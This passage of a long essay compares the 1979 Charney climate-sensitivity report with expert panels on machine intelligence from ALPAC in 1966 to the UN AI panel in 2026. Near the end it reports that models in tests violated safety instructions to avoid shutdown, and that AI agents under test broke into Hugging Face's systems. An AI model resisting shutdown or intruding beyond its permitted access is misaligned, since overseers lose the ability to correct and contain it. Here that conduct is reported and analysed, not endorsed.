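Later estimates of each feedback drew on physical theory, observations and detailed simulations of clouds. By then, satellites had recorded how low clouds over the oceans respond when the water below them warms, which Charney's panel could only guess at. Most of this evidence suggested that these clouds thin or shrink, letting in more sunlight and adding to the warming.

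The historical record gives a separate estimate. If ΔF is the change in forcing since the nineteenth century, ΔN the part of it that is still heating the oceans, and ΔT the warming so far, the feedback parameter is

λ = (ΔF − ΔN) / ΔT

In the data Forster and colleagues used, ΔF was about 2.2 watts per square metre, ΔN about 0.6 and ΔT about 1.0°C. This gives a λ of 1.6. Dividing the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.9, by 1.6 gives a sensitivity of about 2.5°C.

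ΔF is the weak point because nobody knows precisely how much industrial haze has offset the greenhouse gases. Adding or subtracting 0.7 watts per square metre, roughly the uncertainty about the haze, changes the answer to 1.7 or 4.4°C, a spread that covers almost all of Charney's range.

The pattern effect is a further problem. The tropical oceans have warmed most where they were already warm, and this pattern favours clouds that reflect sunlight. If the cooler regions catch up, the clouds will reflect less and the planet will warm more than the record so far suggests. This is the main reason scientists now think the low estimates of 2013 were too low.

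Past climates provide the third kind of evidence. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the Earth was 3 to 7°C colder than in recent millennia. About three million years ago, when the air contained more carbon dioxide than before industrialization, it was 1 to 5°C warmer. Sherwood and colleagues estimated what had forced each change and inferred a most likely sensitivity of about 2.5°C from cold periods and 3.2°C from warm ones.

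To combine the evidence, they estimated how probable each set of observations would be at a given sensitivity and multiplied the results. If three independent kinds of evidence each support 1.5°C a fifth as strongly as they support 3°C, together they support it 1/125 as strongly, even though none comes close to ruling it out alone.

The calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. The historical record was the strongest evidence against low values, and the ice age was the strongest against high ones. When the group left out the historical record, the cold periods or the warm periods, one at a time, the 90% range stayed within 2.0 to 5.1°C. The starting assumptions affected the upper end of the range more than the lower end. The upper end of the 90% range rose from 4.7 to 5.7°C when the group began by treating all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally probable,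 instead of all values of the feedbacks.

A year later Forster and colleagues adopted a similar range for the IPCC. They no longer counted the sensitivities of climate models as evidence in their own right, though they still used models to interpret observations. They also used some judgement in setting their "likely" range at 2.5 to 4°C, with each end about halfway between the best estimate of 3°C and the corresponding end of the 90% range, 2 to 5°C.

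The two assessments confirm each other less strongly than they might seem to, because Piers Forster, Kyle Armour, Thorsten Mauritsen and Masahiro Watanabe worked on both. The results still count against the idea that anchoring alone kept the range in place, since most of the probability stayed within Charney's range even after a group had examined the evidence afresh. They also show that a consensus can move when people change how they reach it. It is hard to say how much sooner that could have happened, because a committee using the same method in 2001 would have had much less evidence. Forster and colleagues estimate that research since 2013 has halved the uncertainty about clouds.

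### When agreement counts as evidence

Several experts who agree are more convincing than one only if they could have been wrong in different ways. If they all rely on the same data, or adjust their answers towards the same published number, their agreement may add very little.

A standard formula makes this precise. Take n estimates that are equally reliable, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Averaging them reduces the uncertainty only as much as averaging this many independent estimates would:

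n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The Charney panel had five model runs from two groups. Nobody knows how closely the runs' errors were correlated, but if the correlation was 0.6, the five runs were equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent estimates. Averaging them would then have reduced the error by only 18%, compared with 55% for five independent runs.

Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps. With ρ still at 0.6, forty models count as 1.6 independent estimates, and the total can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however many are added. By contrast, three kinds of evidence with a correlation of only 0.1 count as 2.5. Forster and colleagues explain that modern climate modeling groups often borrow code, and sometimes whole components, from one another. The same arithmetic would apply to a survey of experts on AI risk who had all read the same few arguments.

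This is why Sherwood and colleagues worked so hard to check whether their three kinds of evidence could be wrong together. They often found that an error would push two of them in opposite directions. If scientists overestimate how much industrial haze cools the planet, for instance, the historical record makes sensitivity look too high. Overestimating the cooling from ice-age dust would make it look too low.

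The pattern effect was the main exception. If the uneven warming of the tropical oceans is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, then both the feedback estimates and the historical estimate are too high. When the group tested this possibility, the 90% range from those two kinds of evidence widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. But the group could test only the shared errors it had thought of, and the actual correlation also depends on any it missed.

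### What a consensus can leave out

Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill, Mort Webster and Shardul Agrawala (2007) warned in *The Limits of Consensus* that consensus estimates draw attention to the expected outcome and away from unlikely but severe ones. Their main example was sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, and most people quoted that range. It left out the danger that worried some specialists most, that ice sheets would begin to flow much faster into the sea, because scientists could not agree on how to model it.

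van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010), in *Beyond consensus*, extend the criticism. They write that consensus panels tend to stay close to earlier consensus positions and to give little prominence to early signs of large impacts. They would prefer assessments that are open about ignorance and dissent, though they concede that these could obscure what nearly everyone agrees on.

For climate sensitivity, the severe outcomes lie above the range, and someone who remembers only "3°C" won't know how likely they might be. Sherwood and colleagues put the chance of a value over 4.5°C at 7% in their main calculation, but at up to 18% under other plausible assumptions.

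High values also matter out of proportion to their probability, because damage grows faster than temperature. Suppose damage rises with the square of the warming, and sensitivity is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5°C. The average damage is then (1.5² + 4.5²) / 2 = 11.25 units, compared with 9 if sensitivity were certain to be 3°C. So uncertainty alone adds 25% to the expected damage. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) make this argument and add that the real distribution is skewed towards high values, which raises the expected damage further.

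Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2025), in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness*, find that a policymaker who takes the narrower 2021 range at face value would be less willing to act than one who uses the 2013 range. They find that this may reverse if the policymaker instead treats the new assessment as evidence to combine with earlier beliefs.

The IPCC has partly addressed Oppenheimer's objection. In 2021 Forster and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out a sensitivity above 5°C and had less confidence in that bound than in the others. They recommended using the most sensitive models to study unlikely, high-impact warming.

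### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

James Hansen, whose model supplied the upper end of Charney's range, thinks the consensus estimate is too low. In *Global warming in the pipeline*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2022) concluded from ice-age evidence that sensitivity is at least about 4°C and probably between 3.5 and 5.5°C. They gave 4.8°C in the version published in 2023, and Hansen's group estimated about 4.5°C in 2025.

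Much of the disagreement is over two numbers, the ice-age cooling and the forcing that caused it. Sensitivity is roughly 4 watts per square metre multiplied by the cooling and divided by the forcing. With 5°C of cooling and a forcing of 8 watts per square metre, it is 2.5°C. With 7°C of cooling and the same forcing, it is 3.5°C, and it reaches 4.7°C only if the forcing was also smaller, about 6 watts per square metre. Hansen's group favours the larger cooling, which Sherwood and colleagues place at the extreme end of the available estimates. Hansen's group also treats ice-age dust as a feedback, whereas Sherwood's group counts it as part of the forcing. Hansen's treatment is reasonable because dust does respond to climate, but an ice-age world had far more dust to lose as it warmed than today's world has, so that feedback may be a poor guide to the future.

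*Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, by Vincent Cooper and colleagues (2024), raised another difficulty. The large northern ice sheets concentrated the cooling at high latitudes, where feedbacks amplify it most, so a planet warming from carbon dioxide alone should respond less strongly. After correcting for this and adding the other kinds of evidence, Cooper and colleagues obtained a best estimate of 2.9°C and a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.5°C.

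Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, argues that the consensus estimate is too high. In *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (2022), he reworked the Sherwood calculation with a different statistical method and several different inputs, and got a central estimate of about 2.2°C. The structure of the calculation evidently does not determine the answer, which depends a good deal on whose judgement is used to choose the inputs.

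Satellite measurements now make such a low figure harder to accept. They show that the Earth has been gaining heat faster since the start of the century, largely because it reflects less sunlight. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (Myhre et al., 2025) compared this record with climate models and found that those with sensitivities below 2.5°C could not reproduce it.

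Hansen goes further and takes the loss of reflected sunlight as evidence that clouds are strongly amplifying the warming. That is possible, but the air over China and the main shipping routes has also become cleaner, which reduces reflected sunlight. The satellite record covers only about 25 years, short enough for natural swings in cloud cover to matter. The record is also better evidence against low sensitivities than for very high ones. Forster and colleagues found that models with sensitivities above 5°C generally warmed more than the Earth had since the 1970s.

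The IPCC has not revised its figure since 2021, and *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC* (Somerville, 2025) still gives 3°C as the panel's latest best estimate. The remaining uncertainty affects how people interpret good news about emissions. Climate researchers no longer treat one widely used scenario of very high emissions as realistic. But Detlef van Vuuren, who develops such scenarios, told Carbon Brief in 2026 that this does not rule out the temperatures associated with it, partly because they also depend on climate sensitivity.

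## What expert panels said about machine intelligence from 1966 to 2019

Several expert panels assessed machine intelligence between 1966 and 2019, for governments, research funders or the field itself. The earliest judged whether the technology worked well enough to deserve funding. Later panels considered whether it might become dangerous, and most concluded that human-level machines were too distant to worry about. None of them gave a probability or an error range for when such machines would arrive, so nobody could test their forecasts as climate scientists later tested the Charney panel's estimate of 3°C.

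### Machine translation, 1966

In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the director of the National Science Foundation, asked the Academy for advice on machine translation. He wrote on behalf of the Foundation, the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency, which had funded such research for about a decade. The Academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to Hutchins (1996), the other members were a psychologist, two linguists (one of whom soon resigned), an AI researcher, and two former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned with the field.

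ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared machines with human translators on cost, speed and quality. The committee chose this comparison because it reasoned that the agencies could justify machine translation research either as science or as a way to improve translation, and that they had mostly wanted better translation. The report's main example was an Air Force unit whose staff corrected the computer's English before anyone used it.

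| | Air Force machine translation, corrected by people | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 words | $36 | $40 from Air Force staff, $33 from contractors, $16 from a government translation service |
| Time | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent documents | Contractors took 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words; the service promised 50 pages in 15 days |
| Readers' comprehension of physics texts | 13% lower than with human translation | The standard for comparison |

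The service charged per English word, while the other prices are per Russian word. English usually needs more words than Russian, so the service's price advantage was smaller than it looks, but still large. Readers took 21% longer to read the machine's physics texts when no human had corrected them, and their comprehension was 29% lower. One system translated the Russian name for guinea pigs almost literally, as "maritime piglets".

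ALPAC also found no shortage of human translators. The government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. The committee concluded that there was no useful machine translation and no predictable prospect of any. It recommended practical aids for human translators and support for computational linguistics as a science.

Hutchins thinks ALPAC was right to be sceptical but finds faults in its case. ALPAC compared the output of general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with sentences from a 1954 demonstration designed for a small set of sentences. When ALPAC had translators try correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating, six about the same and eight easier, yet the report dwelt on the complaints. ALPAC also considered only the government's need to read Russian and left out commercial uses.

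According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Some of the decline came before the report. Georgetown University's project received no funding after 1963, and three other projects had closed by 1964. The University of Texas project continued until 1975. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects.

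Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy committee that reviewed the ALPAC report, attached a letter warning that officials who read the report in isolation might cut more than it advised and end support for computational linguistics too. He included Pierce's recommendation of $2.5 to $3 million a year for that research.

ALPAC had all four features of the Charney report: a formal request, an answerable question, an agreed finding and the Academy's name. So the Academy had a workable way of assessing machine intelligence thirteen years before the Woods Hole meeting, and the agencies had used it to find out whether their spending was worthwhile.

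### James Lighthill's survey, 1972–1973

Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, similarly asked for a survey to guide decisions on AI grants, as McCarthy recalled in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. The council deliberately chose an outsider, James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished in July 1972. The council published his survey with replies from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues.

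Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He saw respectable if disappointing progress in two of them, advanced automation and computer models of the nervous system. He called the third part, which lay between them, "building robots," and it included any program that imitated human abilities such as conversation or problem solving without doing a useful job. He thought this work had largely failed, and that the case for treating AI as a single field had failed with it.

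Lighthill thought the main obstacle was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at every step, it must check a million sequences to look six steps ahead and a billion to look nine. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look only three steps further. Programs did well only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". Lighthill cited ALPAC's "careful review" as evidence, so the Academy's judgement of Russian translation also counted against AI in Britain.

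Lighthill was not fully independent. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the council steered the report at the outset, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer "quite a strong" one. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical problems, so he was likely to judge programs that stacked simulated blocks harshly.

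Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that Lighthill's middle category was basic research and that the other two could hardly flourish without it. The BBC broadcast a debate between Lighthill and three of his critics in June 1973. Even so, British academics and the council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the next attempt at a major programme came only after a review meeting in 1982.

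Lighthill's survey is a better test of whether visible disagreement weakens an assessment than Thomas Schelling's little-read letter of 1980. The survey gave one man's view and appeared in the same volume as his critics, yet it still had a large effect. Presumably it helped that the council behind the survey also controlled the grants.

Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He took the letters as a sign that the field still overpromised, and he refused to base any decision on speculation about the next century. Nobody had asked him or ALPAC to consider what would follow if the research succeeded.

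### What the Academy studied instead

The Academy's later computing studies were mostly about how people might use computers or attack them. For *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), Alan Westin and Michael Baker visited organisations that kept computerised records on individuals. They found that computers had so far mostly sped up existing record-keeping, and argued for stronger privacy safeguards. In *Technology and Employment* (1987), a panel under the economist Richard Cyert judged that automation was unlikely to cause mass unemployment. Another committee returned to the subject in *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017) and asked for better data to track the effects.

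*Computers at Risk* (1991) came the closest of these to warning of a catastrophe. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, requested it, and David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chaired the committee. Its members wrote that the country depended on computers that attackers could subvert, and that the country had been lucky to avoid a systematic attack on critical systems. They called for common security principles and a new foundation to promote them.

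The Academy was therefore willing to warn of a computer disaster that had not yet happened. But the attackers it warned about were people, and the committee could point to known weaknesses and smaller incidents. A committee on machine intelligence risk would have had far less such evidence in 1991.

### The first panels on long-term risk

AI researchers themselves convened a panel on long-term risk in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. AAAI charged them with considering, among other things, the prospect of machines reaching or surpassing human intelligence.

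AAAI also asked the panel to sort the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety about AI. The panel met at Asilomar, California, on the model of a 1975 conference where biologists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report, described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly design more intelligent machines, and about large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested explaining to the public why such radical outcomes were unlikely, and it wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave.

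The participants knew the technology as well as anyone, but they were judging their own field, and no official had asked for their answer. Selman recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that they had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside AI, and researchers found them alarmist. Selman wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

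A comment printed with the 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's report contrasted superhuman AI with climate change. The commenter argued that no one need "cry in the wilderness" about superhuman AI because more and more people would join the work, mostly for happy reasons. But people who join a field to build something will not necessarily study how it could go wrong.

Horvitz then helped set up a standing series of studies at Stanford University, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced its roots to the AAAI panel. The first AI100 panel, under Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, reported in 2016 on how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel wrote that nobody had built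 machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to do so in the near future.

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of government officials. The officials agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive for at least decades. They concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, but they wanted the government to monitor milestones in the technology. The forecast of "at least decades" was the closest any of these panels came to an estimate, though it was only a lower limit, with no probability attached and no calculation behind it.

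The three groups agreed, but they were not independent. Stone and four other members of the 17-person AI100 panel had served on the AAAI panel, and the White House committee adopted the view of the same expert community. A third report therefore adds little evidence to the first, as with the climate models that shared code.

### JASON's report of January 2017

JASON, whose climate study had prompted the White House to consult the Academy in 1979, studied AI in the summer of 2016 at the request of the Defense Department's office for research and engineering. The resulting report was *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a machine that could perform any task a human might do.

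The department wanted such machines. It wrote in its statement of work that existing robots coped badly with unfamiliar surroundings, and that it had to develop the science of general intelligence to build better ones. It then asked JASON four questions.

| The department's question | JASON's answer |
|---|---|
| Have the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire general knowledge happened? | Generally no; progress continues one subject area at a time |
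| Can we create elements of general intelligence for reasoning and planning in open-ended settings? | Deep learning works in some such settings, but not because anyone has created elements of general intelligence |
| Does neuroscience tell us enough to build machines that users trust and that represent users' goals? | No on trust; considerable potential on goals |
| Can we trust and verify AI agents, given the concerns in the 2015 open letter? | Methods for checking them are immature |

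Only the last question was about safety. It referred to a January 2015 letter, signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among others, about the benefits and possible dangers of AI. The department did not ask how likely a catastrophe was or how people might control a machine more capable than themselves.

The report does not name its authors, whereas the 1979 climate study listed all eleven. JASON heard from officials and researchers on three days in June and July. The speakers included Peter Norvig of Google; Thomas Dietterich, who had sat on the AAAI panel and was now AAAI's president; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who spoke on the prospects for general intelligence. Russell was already a prominent advocate of research on controlling advanced AI.

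JASON wrote in its introduction that the claimed existential threats from superhuman AI "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It argued that such fears concern AGI, which would have goals and intentions of its own, and that AGI was a small research area with little success to show. The recent advances had come from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and JASON thought they might affect AGI only modestly. It therefore saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

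The evidence for this was thin. JASON cited a newspaper article for the warnings, Wikipedia for the definition of AGI, and the AI100 panel for the reassuring conclusion. It offered no survey of what most computer scientists thought. The department had written in its own statement of work that "many leading AI researchers" had expressed concern in the open letter, and Selman had described a change of mood in the field. AI100 was also not a fully separate source, because one of its panelists, William Press, was a longstanding member of JASON.

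The argument also depended on a firm line between AI and AGI, but JASON did not think one existed and conceded that successes in AI kept moving the boundary. In 1997 the *New York Times* had written that a computer able to beat a human Go champion would be a sign that machine intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. Google's AlphaGo did so in 2016, and JASON observed that it had needed no breakthrough in general cognition.

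That observation may mean that Go never required general intelligence, so the victory revealed little about AGI. But if deep learning keeps mastering tasks that people thought needed general intelligence, it will eventually matter little whether anyone calls the result AGI. JASON came close to this second reading when it considered a street photograph. No machine of the time could discuss whether one person in the photograph was going to put money in another's tip bag, but JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning would do so with a large enough data set.

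### Reliability without an estimate of risk

JASON was much more worried about ordinary reliability. A neural network may have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, set automatically during training, so engineers cannot work out how it will respond to every possible input. JASON gave the example of a network that identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that looked like random noise, people still saw a panda, but the network classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

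The size of the input helps to explain how this can happen. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains 3 million numbers. Suppose each can vary from 0 to 1 and affects the network's answer equally. Changing every number by 0.007 in the direction that favours "gibbon" then has the same total effect as changing 21,000 of them by a full 1. Random noise would not have worked, because the changes had to be in the right direction, which the researchers had calculated for each number.

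JASON judged that such errors might be tolerable in some commercial products but probably not in weapons, and it recommended that the department support a proper discipline of AI engineering. This was a useful answer to the fourth question. It also bears on long-term risk, because a powerful system without a will of its own could still do great damage while pursuing a task that people had specified badly or that it had misunderstood. JASON treated reliability and existential danger as separate subjects.

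JASON's 2017 report to the Department of Defense did not give a date or a probability for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It advised the department to keep its spending on AGI modest because the area was not advancing rapidly. JASON's 1979 climate report, by comparison, had estimated when atmospheric carbon dioxide would double and how much the Earth would warm.

The report did contain what JASON needed to ask a question like Charney's. JASON wrote that networks improved when their size, training data and computing power all grew together, and that doubling both the network and the data would quadruple the training time. By its figures, training a network took 10^18 to 10^21 arithmetic operations. Charney's panel had taken a doubling of carbon dioxide as given and asked what would follow. JASON could similarly have asked what networks might do with 10,000 times as much computing power,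 enough to make both the network and the data a hundred times larger.

An answer in 2017 would have been largely guesswork, because researchers had not yet measured how performance improved over such a range. But the question was realistic, since by 2023 the largest training runs used about 10^25 operations, 10,000 times the top of JASON's range.

Readers took different things from the JASON report. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) began its notice with the unforeseen successes of neural networks. ITPro's headline, *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, went well beyond what JASON had claimed. JASON said that there were no present signs of a revolution in AGI, and it ruled out nothing about the longer term.

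No official followed Frank Press's 1979 example and asked the Academy for a second opinion. The department had little reason to seek one after receiving a reassuring answer. Defence researchers could also leave the subject out. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019) limited its own AI study to narrow AI and excluded general AI.

### Judgements that events have overtaken

| Judgement | What happened |
|---|---|
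| ALPAC, 1966: no predictable prospect of useful machine translation | True for many years; neural networks now translate general text well enough for everyday use |
| Lighthill, 1972: machine recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach" | The US Post Office was using a neural network to read digits by the 1990s |
| Lighthill, 1972: chess masters easily beat the best programs | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
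| Lighthill, 1972: researchers should not expect a general learning system with a large knowledge base before 2000 | Correct |
| AI100, 2016: machines with long-term goals of their own unlikely in the near future | Partly overtaken; AI agents now pursue long tasks independently, though people usually set the goals |
| White House, 2016: general AI at least decades away | Not strictly testable before about 2036, but much harder to defend |
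| JASON, 2017: deep learning may affect AGI only modestly | Overtaken; today's general-purpose systems are deep neural networks |

The panels usually judged the technology of their day correctly. Lighthill's correspondents who expected superhuman machines by 2000 were wrong, and more money would not have enabled ALPAC's critics to produce a good general translator in 1966. The panels did worse when they used the limits of current methods to estimate how far away general ability was. ALPAC at least quoted the researcher Victor Yngve, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would come but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon.

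JASON's mistake is the most instructive because the group had identified the right technology. It described deep learning at length and understood that more data and computing power improved it, but still expected general ability to come, if at all, from something else. By 2026 a single deep-learning model could translate, write software, prove theorems and discuss a photograph. Elsewhere JASON was too optimistic. In its summary it attributed the delay in self-driving cars more to policy than to technology, though in a later chapter it warned that military ground vehicles would need at least a decade of difficult work.

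Several of these judgements are hard to score because phrases such as "imminent", "near future" and "no present signs" are vague. An official deciding in 2017 whether to fund safety research would have wanted to know whether a panel meant a 1% or a 30% chance of general AI within twenty years, and could not have told from this wording.

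## How the AI risk assessments of the 2020s compare with the Charney report

Since 2023, world leaders and the UN General Assembly have formally asked for assessments of advanced AI. The resulting assessments treat loss of human control as a serious possibility, which most earlier panels did not. But they give no probability or range, so an official still cannot tell whether that means 1% or 30%. The nearest thing to a single number comes from a survey of experts, a much weaker basis than Charney's panel had for its estimate.

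### The International AI Safety Report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, world leaders asked for evidence to guide decisions about general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of tasks. This led to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

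Governments backed the report by nominating advisers, who commented on the draft but had no power to approve or block it. Thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the first edition. For the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 29 countries and the same three organisations. The list includes China but not the United States, which had nominated an adviser the first time.

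It is less clear who decides what the International AI Safety Report contains. Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, but also that the chair, Bengio, has "ultimate responsibility" for it. Presumably the writers settle most questions together and Bengio decides the rest. The report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government, whereas an Academy consensus report represents the position of its committee and of the institution.

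This arrangement lets people who disagree sharply work on the same report. Contributors to the second edition include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who studies how AI might rapidly speed up its own development. The first edition reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. This was more candid than JASON's 2017 appeal to what "most computer scientists" thought, but it gave officials little to plan with.

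Specialists review the early drafts. The government nominees, a group of senior researchers, civil society groups and companies then comment on a full draft. The writing team decides which comments to accept, whereas an Academy committee has to satisfy an independent monitor. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. They hold much of the evidence, so the writing team should ask them for corrections, but they also have a commercial interest in how the report describes the danger.

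The second edition narrowed its subject to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It still covered eight kinds of risk, from fraud to lost jobs, as well as what AI can do and how people can manage it. Loss of control takes up about eight pages, whereas nearly all of the Charney report's 22 pages deal with one question.

Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Hardly any outcome could prove this wrong. They seem to have recognised the problem, because they also drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make the scenarios and forecasts more specific.

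### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly set up a body with a wider subject, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to the United Nations, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two of the members are American. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs.

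The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, in time for a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. It had to consider the opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI, so it wrote about farming, schools, deepfakes and neglected languages as well as dangerous capabilities. Its account of the process describes a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, but mentions no outside review. The members claim "a broad consensus", and none has to endorse every point.

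AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The panel writes that the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. In laboratory tests, models have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. But the panel does not estimate how large the risk is now or how fast it is growing.

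The panel gave a central estimate for the economy, quoting a survey with a median forecast of about 1.2% annual growth in US productivity by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Economists have an agreed definition of productivity and decades of statistics on it, and neither exists for loss of control. The panel also listed seven examples of questions it could not yet answer confidently, including the effects on jobs and the danger of biological misuse. It did not list loss of control, although it had given no estimate of that risk.

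Officials who find the same warning in the UN report and the International AI Safety Report should give it less weight than if it came from two independent assessments. Bengio helps to lead both, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir served on the UN panel and as senior advisers to Bengio's report, and the UN panel cites that report repeatedly.

The UN panel has more political legitimacy than Charney's group, in the sense that the people affected had some say in it. Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that scientific panels must balance such legitimacy with scientific credibility, and lose their authority when they fail to. The vote of 117 to 2 is good evidence of legitimacy in most of the world. However, according to the panel's figures, one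 of the two countries that voted no has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

At the launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Governments now know that a broad group of scientists considers the danger real, but they cannot learn from the report whether it is great enough to justify, say, delaying a new model by a year.

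### A brief on one incident

On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a much narrower brief on loss of control. It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio listed three conditions that researchers had long associated with losing control of an AI system: it has a goal that its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings stops it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

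The UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Charney's panel had taken a similar position on the oceans when it warned that the lack of a clear warming signal was no reason for comfort. But Charney's panel compared independently built models to estimate a quantity, whereas the UN panel had a single incident, which it considered alongside wider research. One incident can show that such an event is possible, but not how often similar events will happen or how much worse they could get.

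Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN's AI panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical puzzle about AI goals. This objection is only partly right. The panel wrote that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned about the agents' apparent willingness to break safety instructions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson also ask why the panel chose this incident, and they criticise the panel as opaque.

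The question about the choice of case is harder to dismiss. The General Assembly lets the panel issue briefs on whatever subjects it thinks necessary, so the panel chose both the incident and the timing of its brief, which came out as world leaders were gathering in New York. Charney's panel, by contrast, could point to a letter from the White House requesting its study.

### The Academy's work on AI

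The Academy has produced one AI study that closely resembles the Charney report. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Defense Department to commission a study of how AI might increase biological threats, and the Academy published the resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025. The committee concluded that the AI tools of the time could help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules but could not design a new virus. The headline of the announcement, listed in the National Academies' running list of their AI work, *Artificial Intelligence*, was that AI could strengthen US biosecurity but that its misuse would need to be monitored and limited.

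This study had all four features of the Charney report, including a formal request and the Academy's name. But it was about people misusing AI to make weapons. It also judged what existing tools could do, and those findings may soon be outdated because the field moves fast.

In June 2026 the Academy published a "rapid expert consultation", a shorter and faster form of advice, on AI and cybersecurity. The Academy's announcement, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), names three of the consultation's authors and says that a private family fund paid for the work. It mentions no government department that asked for it. The consultation predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term, because it reduces the time and skill an attack requires, but that the advantage could later shift to defenders. It says the central task for policymakers is to shorten the time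 before that shift. The announcement does not give even a rough estimate of how long that might be.

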